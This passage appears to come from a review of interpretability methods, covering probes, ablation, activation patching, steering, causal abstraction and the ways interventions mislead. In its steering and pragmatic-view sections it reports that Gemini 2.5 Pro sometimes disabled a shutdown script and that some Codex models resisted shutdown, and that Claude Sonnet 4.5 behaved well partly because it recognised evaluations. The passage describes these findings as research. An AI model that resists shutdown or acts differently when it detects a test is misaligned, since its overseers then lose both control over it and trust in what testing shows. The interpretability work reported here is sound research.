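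Activations can also encode the same kind of information differently from one task to another. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did badly on unfamiliar tasks, but new linear probes trained on those tasks could perform well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed, particularly for long answers.

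To show that a probe relied on an accompanying property, researchers therefore need to know what changed and which way the scores should move. The reversed scores on negated statements and rival prompts are strong evidence because a specific rival property predicts the reversal. A drop in the average score is weaker evidence. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language proficiency scored 37.9 per cent lower on other collections of learners' texts. The paper suggests that the probes had picked up the language and topic of the texts, but the drop alone does not prove it.

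In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe for errors in keeping track of information in the prompt stayed more reliable than the model's own confidence in all six models when the tests used new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. Its average advantage was 0.100. These results make it less likely that the probe depended on the vocabulary or the distracting text, but they cannot rule out another property that changed along with the target in every test. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge a similar limit on their own results, because simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

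### Readable but not necessarily used

Data that separate the intended property from every plausible rival can confirm that a probe reads that property, but the network may still not use it. For example, a network that relies on grass to recognise cows can still represent cow shape. To find out whether the network uses the property, researchers have to change something inside the network, for instance by removing the property and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

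Ying and colleagues took the direction from which truth could be read best across all their data sets and added it to the activations of a smaller Llama model. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Adding the direction weakened this preference by 0.07 on a logarithmic scale. Directions that worked only on particular kinds of truth strengthened it by 0.05 on average, although the one for sycophancy weakened it more than the general direction did. These effects are small, but they show that the direction that generalises best in a reading test need not be the best one for changing the model's answers.

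Jayabahu found a larger gap between how well a probe reads a feature and how much its direction changes the answers. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of prompt read the true bit perfectly, but adding its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested. In a model that lied because of its instructions, when the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers varied between 37 and 52 per cent with the same kind of direction. It varied between 16 and 93 per cent with the direction from ally prompts alone, even though that direction read the true bit less accurately.

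The prompt in this game states the secret bit, so the perfect probe may have been reading a copy of the input that the model kept but did not use when answering. The other direction's stronger effect does not prove that the model uses that direction either. Jayabahu added the same amount on every trial, which could have made the model more likely to answer "1" whatever the true bit was.

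## Changing a feature inside the network

Researchers use four main methods to test whether a network uses information that a probe can read: ablation, activation patching, steering and interchange interventions. In all four, the researcher records the output of a normal run, changes an activation partway through another run, lets the later layers compute as usual, and compares the outputs. The methods differ in what replaces the original activation and in how specific the researcher's prediction of the result is, and these choices determine what a change in the output means.

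### Ablation

To ablate a neuron or a larger component, a researcher overwrites its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over a data set. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.0 on almost all text and 5.2 on French text. Setting it to its average removes little besides the French signal, while setting it to zero also removes a constant that later layers may depend on.

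If the feature is a direction or an item in a learned dictionary, the researcher subtracts only its contribution:

new activation = old activation − strength of the feature × its direction

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, so the measured effect of ablating a feature depends on the baseline. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction in both runs and remove the feature from one. Comparing the ablated run with the untouched network would mix the feature's effect with that of the reconstruction error.

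A change in the output shows that the feature made a difference on the tested inputs, but its effect may differ between them. Hoang and colleagues removed the same item in many contexts in the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared how the scores for the next word changed. Few items had a consistent effect, and one of their tasks suggests why. The prompt contains a string of random words and later repeats its start, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. An item that helps with copying supports "enlarged" in one prompt and a different word in another. Removing it can therefore harm the model's predictions in every prompt, even though the item doesn't favour any particular word.

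### Activation patching

An activation carries information about many things at once, and ablating it disturbs all of them. Patching changes only what differs between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
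3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat this for other layers and positions.

Both prompts are in English and have a location as the answer. A component that handles only the language has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it has little effect. The researcher could find that component by patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt. A positive result shows that the patched activation carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

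Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give a formula for the size of the effect. They compare "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measure the model's preference for a plural verb:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

effect of a = m("The teacher", with a set to its value for "The teachers") − m("The teacher")

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The teacher" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.08 and "are" 0.01, so m is −2.08. After "The teachers" the probabilities are swapped and m is 2.08. If patching one activation makes both probabilities 0.04, m rises from −2.08 to 0. This effect of 2.08 is half the difference between the two prompts.

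Measuring every activation this way takes a separate run for each, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects instead. They multiply the gradient, which is how fast m changes as the activation changes, by the difference between the activation's two values. This simple estimate was accurate except in some early parts of the network, where it was too low, so they used a more careful version in their experiments.

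### Restoring a behaviour and destroying it

Patching can work in two directions. Suppose a "clean" prompt produces some behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt does not. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

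The two tests can disagree about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that produces the answer using information from components A and B:

| How C works | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | Behaviour disappears |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect |

Suppose component C depends on components A and B. If C needs both, restoring A has no effect while B is still corrupted, but if either one is enough, C still works when only A is corrupted. Real networks contain both arrangements, including spare components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

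Even a successful restoration may reveal only the last step of a process. In another invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron then combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words restores "Prize", because that activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. The head and both words are still corrupted in this run. Noising, by contrast, reveals the head, the neuron and both words.

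Marks and colleagues applied both kinds of test to circuits that choose between singular and plural verbs in Pythia-70M, a small language model. To test sufficiency, they set everything outside the circuit to its average and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the score when the whole model is set to its average values. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. The test of necessity ablated the circuit and kept the rest of the model. Removing a few nodes eliminated the performance, whereas it took the removal of hundreds of neurons to do the same.

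The first comparison somewhat favours the dictionary items because some of the nodes were the autoencoders' errors. Each error node contains everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct in a list of activations, which can be a lot of information. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and found that performance fell sharply without the errors in the main stream of activations. A circuit of 86 nodes that they examined by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

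Researchers can design networks to have smaller circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that language models trained to use few connections had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall performance. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

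### Steering

To steer a model, a researcher chooses a direction, such as the difference between averages, and adds a multiple of it:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The researcher then measures how the behaviour changes with α. If refusals become more common as α rises, the direction gives control over refusal on the tested prompts. Joshi and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the model has an internal variable for refusal. The direction may mix several concepts, or it may change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. They would want to see the direction work on other data, affect little besides refusal, and combine with other interventions as expected.

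This matters when steering is part of a safety test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0 per cent, but the model had also got better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

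The result suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. But if the direction also contained something related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened, but they call it an important possibility to check.

### Adding three numbers

An interchange intervention replaces an activation in the same way as patching, but starts from a hypothesis about how the network solves its task. The hypothesis takes the form of a small causal model that predicts the exact output after the swap. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers without mistakes. According to the hypothesis, it first adds two of them and carries the third separately:

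S1 = first number + second number

output = S1 + third number

Suppose a researcher thinks that a hidden state, L3, holds S1. For the input [1, 3, 5], S1 is 4 and the output is 9. For [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 and the output is 15. If the researcher replaces the 4 with 9 in the first calculation and keeps the third number, the small model gives 9 + 5 = 14. The researcher then makes the same change in the network by copying L3 from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5]. If the network's output changes from 9 to 14, this is evidence that L3 has the same causal role in the network as S1 has in the small model.

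The prediction is useful because other hypotheses lead to different numbers. The table also includes a second swap, which copies L3 from a run on [2, 2, 8] into the run on [1, 3, 5].

| What L3 holds | Output after copying from [4, 5, 6] | Output after copying from [2, 2, 8] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 9 |
| First number only | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 11 |
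| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 12 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 | 9 |

If copying from [4, 5, 6] gave an output of 12, two explanations would remain, and the swap from [2, 2, 8] could separate them. That swap also tests the original hypothesis, under which the output should stay the same because 2 + 2 equals 1 + 3.

Swaps of this kind can't rule out one other explanation, that L3 might store the first two numbers separately and a later layer might add them. Copying in a 4 and a 5 would then have the same effect as copying in their sum. To rule this out, the researcher would have to swap only part of L3. If one part held just the first number, copying that part from [4, 5, 6] would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

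Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps in which the network's output matches the small model's prediction. It can be low even if the network never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. Suppose L3 holds only the first number. The network can still add perfectly, but after a swap its output matches the prediction only if both inputs have the same second number. With random digits from 0 to 9, this happens in one swap out of ten, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 10 per cent. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, Geiger and colleagues found in 2022 that some trained networks had perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy.

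S1 is a causal abstraction of L3 when the outputs match for all inputs. The whole small model is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables has a counterpart in the network and intervening on the counterpart has the same effect as intervening on the variable. The small model then describes how the network behaves both normally and when someone changes its internal state.

Finding the counterparts is difficult because a variable could correspond to any part of a layer or to a combination of parts. There are far too many possibilities to test them all, so researchers often use probes to decide which ones to test. If they are free to change the network, they can also train it on swapped examples until it has the structure they want.

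### What BERT encodes and what it uses

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues compared what a probe can read from a model with what that same model uses, for several properties. This was probably the first such comparison, though they credit earlier work that came close. Giulianelli and colleagues had intervened on the activations of an older type of language model in 2018, and Ravichander and colleagues had shown that networks encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

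One experiment used BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence. The researchers trained a linear probe to read a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until the probe did about as well as always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

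BERT could see the words it had to predict and got 94 per cent right before any removal. The table shows how the accuracy changed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
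| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a readable property that the model did not need at its last layer. Probes recognised them far more often than guessing would, which is right about 59 per cent of the time, but removing them from that layer did not harm BERT's predictions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, the predictions got worse, though not by much for the starts of phrases. The model may use the information early on and still carry it when it is no longer needed.

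Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removing each property (absolute rank correlation of about 0.09, p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, so the result for phrase boundaries is stronger evidence than this figure.

The effect also depended on the kind of word. With the words hidden, removing information about the broad part of speech lowered accuracy for determiners, such as "the", from 82 to 17 per cent, but for nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It seems that BERT could no longer predict whether a grammatical word or a content word belonged in those positions.

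Later work has cast doubt on the very large effects at the top of the table. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the three grammatical properties. With the original method, removing grammatical relations left an accuracy of 8.7 per cent, but removing as many random directions left only 4.7 per cent. Because random damage can also produce such a drop, the drop does not show whether the model uses the property. The same problem appeared for the detailed part of speech.

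They then tried two methods that are more precise, removing only about one direction per label. Mean projection removes the difference between each label's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE removes all the information a linear probe could use, while changing the activations as little as possible.

| Property removed | LEACE | Mean projection |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 86.8 | 79.5 |
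| Detailed part of speech | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Broad part of speech | 90.2 | 86.9 |

Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 94 per cent, so BERT uses all three properties. But removing grammatical relations lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points, not 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries. The original phrase-boundary result is less open to the same objection, because the original method removed only a few dozen directions and accuracy barely changed in the random control.

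### Features that a truth probe shares with the model

Sparse autoencoders allow a similar comparison for the separate features within one probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They ranked 16,384 autoencoder features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with a truth probe, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, compared with less than one expected by chance.

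They ablated groups of items and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 items near the top of both rankings changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. They report that removing items that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random items changed 1 per cent. But removing the probe-only items shifted the probe's own reading by 0.24 in relative terms, compared with 0.05 for the shared items.

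The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the items on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing 28 shared items changed 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for probe-only items and 1.0 per cent for random ones. The shared items also had an advantage because the team had chosen them partly for their influence on the answer. The more informative result is that the items most closely aligned with a truth probe had only a modest effect on the model's answers about which statements were true.

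It is less clear what the shared items represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 of the shared items changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, without improving accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the items carry a truth signal that counts in favour of "True". Items that promote the word "True" whatever the statement would produce the same pattern. A test with the answer words reversed or replaced could help distinguish the two explanations.

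### Stating which quantity an experiment measures

Joshi and colleagues argue that many disagreements about features arise because researchers don't say exactly what they meant to find out from an experiment. They recommend that papers specify three things.

The estimand is the quantity whose exact value would answer the question. For a probe, it is how well the activations predict a property. For an ablation, it is the average change in the output when the feature is removed. The intervention class is the set of changes the researcher considers, such as replacing L3 with its value on any other input. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence leaves open.

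In the addition example, one hypothesis is that L3 holds a sum, and another is that it holds two separate numbers. If the researcher swaps only the whole of L3, both hypotheses predict the same effect on the output, so they belong to the same equivalence class. The effect of these swaps is identifiable, but how L3 stores the numbers is not. Allowing swaps of part of L3 enlarges the intervention class and can distinguish the hypotheses.

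Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a network may require identifying only the group of directions connected with a concept, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions.

A claim can go beyond its evidence by sitting at a higher level of Pearl's causal hierarchy than the evidence supports, or by choosing without a reason among hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Researchers who call a patched set of components "the mechanism" make the second mistake unless they have ruled out other sets that would have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend both denoising and noising as a practical step, although they count necessity as a counterfactual claim that patching cannot establish. Their view of necessity, like their general doubts about counterfactuals, seems too strict for a deterministic network.

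### Fifty papers and their wording

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to find out how often claims go beyond their evidence. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight. It gave each claim one level for the method behind it and one for its wording. For example, the wording "is decodable from" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

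Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent) had wording at a higher level than the method. The difference was one level in 76 cases, typically a patching result described as "the circuit", and two levels in the other 23, as when a probing result became a claim about what the model "encodes". The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain it.

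The figure depends heavily on how one reads a few common words. It falls to 47.0 per cent if gaps that rest only on conventional phrases don't count. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims from fixed instructions. Their rates ranged from 34.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6 per cent for Mistral Large, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 41.9 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement between the seven models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, against the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. For the models' confidence in their own judgements, it was only 0.11. The main annotator had been less confident about claims with larger gaps, but since the models agreed so little on confidence, this pattern may be peculiar to that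 model. Even where the models agreed more, their agreement is not independent confirmation, because all seven had probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature.

The audit's classification is uncertain. It counts "encodes" as counterfactual, but a checklist for authors at the end of the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Many researchers use the word to mean "is decodable from", and under that reading some of the largest gaps would disappear. Joshi and colleagues say that the audit measures how readers could understand a sentence, not whether the finding is correct, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the field is untrustworthy. Several groups had independently replicated the findings of one paper whose wording was overstated. The audit is good evidence that the field lacks a shared vocabulary for causal claims, but weak evidence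 of how many readers the wording misleads.

### The pragmatic view and its critics

Nanda and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, put less weight on identifying a network's true mechanisms and no longer aim for a complete account of how networks work. They judge research by proxy tasks, which have measurable results and stand in for an important goal, such as catching a model that deceives its users. If success on a task would not convince anyone of progress towards the goal, they advise choosing another task.

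They base this on their experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 they tried to reduce the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active dictionary items small, but they could not say what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built from dictionary items would generalise better than ordinary probes, although it was mostly false. They still consider autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

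The pragmatic view allows causal tests, since a proxy task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. The dispute is over how much can be concluded from success on such a task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They recommend continuing to look for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, including by testing on different data. In practice this is close to what Joshi and colleagues ask for, although it leaves researchers to think of the rival explanations without the help of a theory.

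Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the more ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares fixes that nobody understands to changing a program's settings at random until it works again. Someone who knows why a method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail. Gao wants researchers to show that circuits are both necessary and sufficient, but admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, so for now the ambitious approach also relies on imperfect substitutes for its goal.

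An investigation by Nanda and colleagues shows both the strength of the pragmatic approach and the objection to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, so Nanda and colleagues changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else. Gemini then complied every time. This was a direct causal test of the explanation, and it required no access to the model's activations. But when Palisade, another research group, made the same change for OpenAI's Codex models, some of them still occasionally resisted shutdown. Nanda and colleagues suspect that models trained for programming may treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but they could not test this because they had no access to the models' internals.

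## How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can change a network's output exactly as predicted and still support a wrong explanation of how the network normally works. Sometimes the edit creates the mechanism it seems to reveal. In other cases it doesn't, but its measured effect is misleading or fits several explanations equally well.

### Activations that no input produces

Copying part of one activation into another can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that, with enough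 swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neurons' axes. They also tested three common methods on language models: adding the difference between averages, substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping along a trained subspace. All three moved the activations further from their natural distribution than ordinary variation would.

The mismatch can be harmless if it doesn't affect the output of later layers. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v changes nothing after the multiplication. But it could still mislead someone studying the individual products inside the multiplication, which can change even though their sums stay the same.

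Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which the mismatch does harm. It has three hidden units and answers "A" when their total activation is above zero, and "B" otherwise. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. Adding the difference between the A and B averages turns both kinds of B into A:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
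| A, kind 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, kind 1, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, kind 2, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Unit 3 is inactive on every natural input, but it alone produces the new answer, A, for B inputs of kind 1. Someone who records only the answers would count this as evidence about how the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues attribute the whole result to unit 3, although their own numbers show that B inputs of kind 2 get the answer A through unit 1, as some natural A inputs do.

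One remedy they discuss is to move the edited activation back into the region between natural A activations, but this can also discard genuine effects. In this network, it removes both the false success and the genuine one that used unit 1, because both edited activations end up at the midpoint between the two natural A activations, where the total is 0 and the answer is B.

Grant and colleagues also add a penalty when training a subspace, to keep edited activations close to natural ones with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the mismatch without making the swaps less successful. In an artificial task, subspaces trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller mismatch does not rule out hidden pathways like the one through unit 3.

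In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are silent on all the test prompts but can switch on when someone edits the activations, so an intervention can succeed only because of them. Liu and Chen could identify every such intervention by switching the pathways off.

On a task where the model continues a sentence with "he" or "she", these false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, so distance was a poor warning sign. Two common distance measures detected them with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can be enough to open a hidden pathway, whereas a genuine change of answer often takes a larger one.

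Their alternative is to check the later layers. They rerun the edited network while keeping each later neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and calculate

dependence = (preference after the edit − preference with neurons kept in range) / typical natural preference

A high value on this test means the answer depends on activity that does not occur in natural runs. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole combinations with similar natural ones raised the AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these cases, but it stayed at chance for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task.

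### A direction built from two unrelated parts

Researchers often use an algorithm to find the direction to patch. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a direction until swapping activations along it produces the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping activations along such a direction can produce those outputs even if the network does not use that direction.

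The direction combines a disconnected part, which varies with the feature but does not affect later layers, and a dormant part, which could change the output but normally stays constant. Patching along either part alone does not change the output. Patching along their sum does, because it takes the difference measured on the disconnected part and writes it onto the dormant part.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three neurons that copies its input x:

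h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2 × h₂ + h₃

Neuron h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant and h₃ carries the signal. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the sum of h₁ and h₂. The patch takes h₁ + h₂ = 5 from the source run and keeps h₁ − h₂ = 1 from the original run, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had copied h₃ from the source run.

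Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The prompt mentions Mary and John, names John again as the giver of something, and stops before the recipient's name. The model should answer "Mary", and it relies partly on which name came first. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite order, so that a successful patch makes the model answer "John". They trained one direction on the neurons of an MLP layer, a block that processes each position in the text separately. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes little to the task. They trained another direction on the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer.

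| What they patched | Average shift towards the wrong name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the main stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A shift of 100 per cent means the model's preference for the right name has disappeared. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the main stream. The researchers could still find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a direction can have an effect without reflecting anything the layer had learned. They recommend searching in the main stream, because every earlier contribution at that position in the text must pass through it.

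In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They expect genuine directions to have disconnected parts too, because activations naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore. They apply the test to h₃ in the three-neuron network. When they remove its disconnected part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

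That figure depends on the length of the direction being patched. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. If it is restored to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the suspect direction also gives 5 when restored to length 1, and when left short it gives 2.6, which is more than h₃ gives when left short. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' general point better than their own example does.

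Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2 per cent of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to the same signal, so a consistent partial shift from one of them is significant. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to produce that one answer.

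Much of this dispute depends on what the patch is supposed to show. A direction can change the answer even if it does so through a dormant pathway, but a dormant pathway seriously undermines the claim that the MLP layer normally carries the order of the names, because patching the whole layer did not move the answer the right way. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely.

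Liu and Chen's experiments show how readily a search exploits a hidden pathway if there is one. When they trained directions in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful pronoun swaps depended mainly on those pathways. For subject–verb agreement, the share was at most about 7 per cent in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but 17 to 76 per cent in the larger models. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers cut the share for pronouns from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent.

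Such pathways seem to be much rarer in unmodified models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes in any model and task depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen stopped the search from using the most obvious genuine directions, 49 of 154 successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious, although nobody knows whether they used a hidden pathway. The same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of false successes through the more visible planted pathways but at most 2.6 per cent of those through unusual combinations, so it provides almost no evidence about how common the less visible kind is.

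### Components that make up for a loss

An ablation can have a small effect because other components respond to it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what the layer adds to the score of the model's preferred answer if nothing else changes. They also measured its total effect, which is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

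For most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removing it should also disrupt the steps that rely on it. In the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate in this way because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. This model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

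McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of response. Sometimes a later attention layer took over the work. In other cases, later MLP layers that normally lowered the score lowered it less. These invented numbers show why the difference matters:

| Response to the ablation | Layer's contribution | Later layers, before | Later layers, after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers take over | 2.0 | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
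| Later layers stop cancelling | 2.0 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The score falls by 0.6 whether later layers take over after the ablation or normally cancel most of the layer's contribution. In the first case, the drop understates the layer's role, because the layer had been supplying the full 2.0. In the second, it is a fair measure of what the layer adds to the answer. The later layers' response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where almost all of it came from MLP layers cancelling less. The small total effect at that layer is therefore less misleading than the term "self-repair" suggests.

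Layers also partly cancel each other's contributions in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the main stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2, so on average each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

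A direct effect therefore cannot safely replace an ablation, because it includes material that the next layer may remove. The best remedy is to measure both effects and record which later components changed. If one of those components seems to be a backup, researchers can remove it together with the original component. Patrawala and colleagues also suggest that the next layer's corrections help explain why steering often requires a very large multiple of a direction. Such multiples make unnatural activations more likely.

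### Averages that hide different effects

An intervention can have opposite effects on different inputs. Suppose removing a feature lowers the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points on half of the prompts and raises it by 40 on the rest. The average effect is zero, although the feature affects refusal on every prompt.

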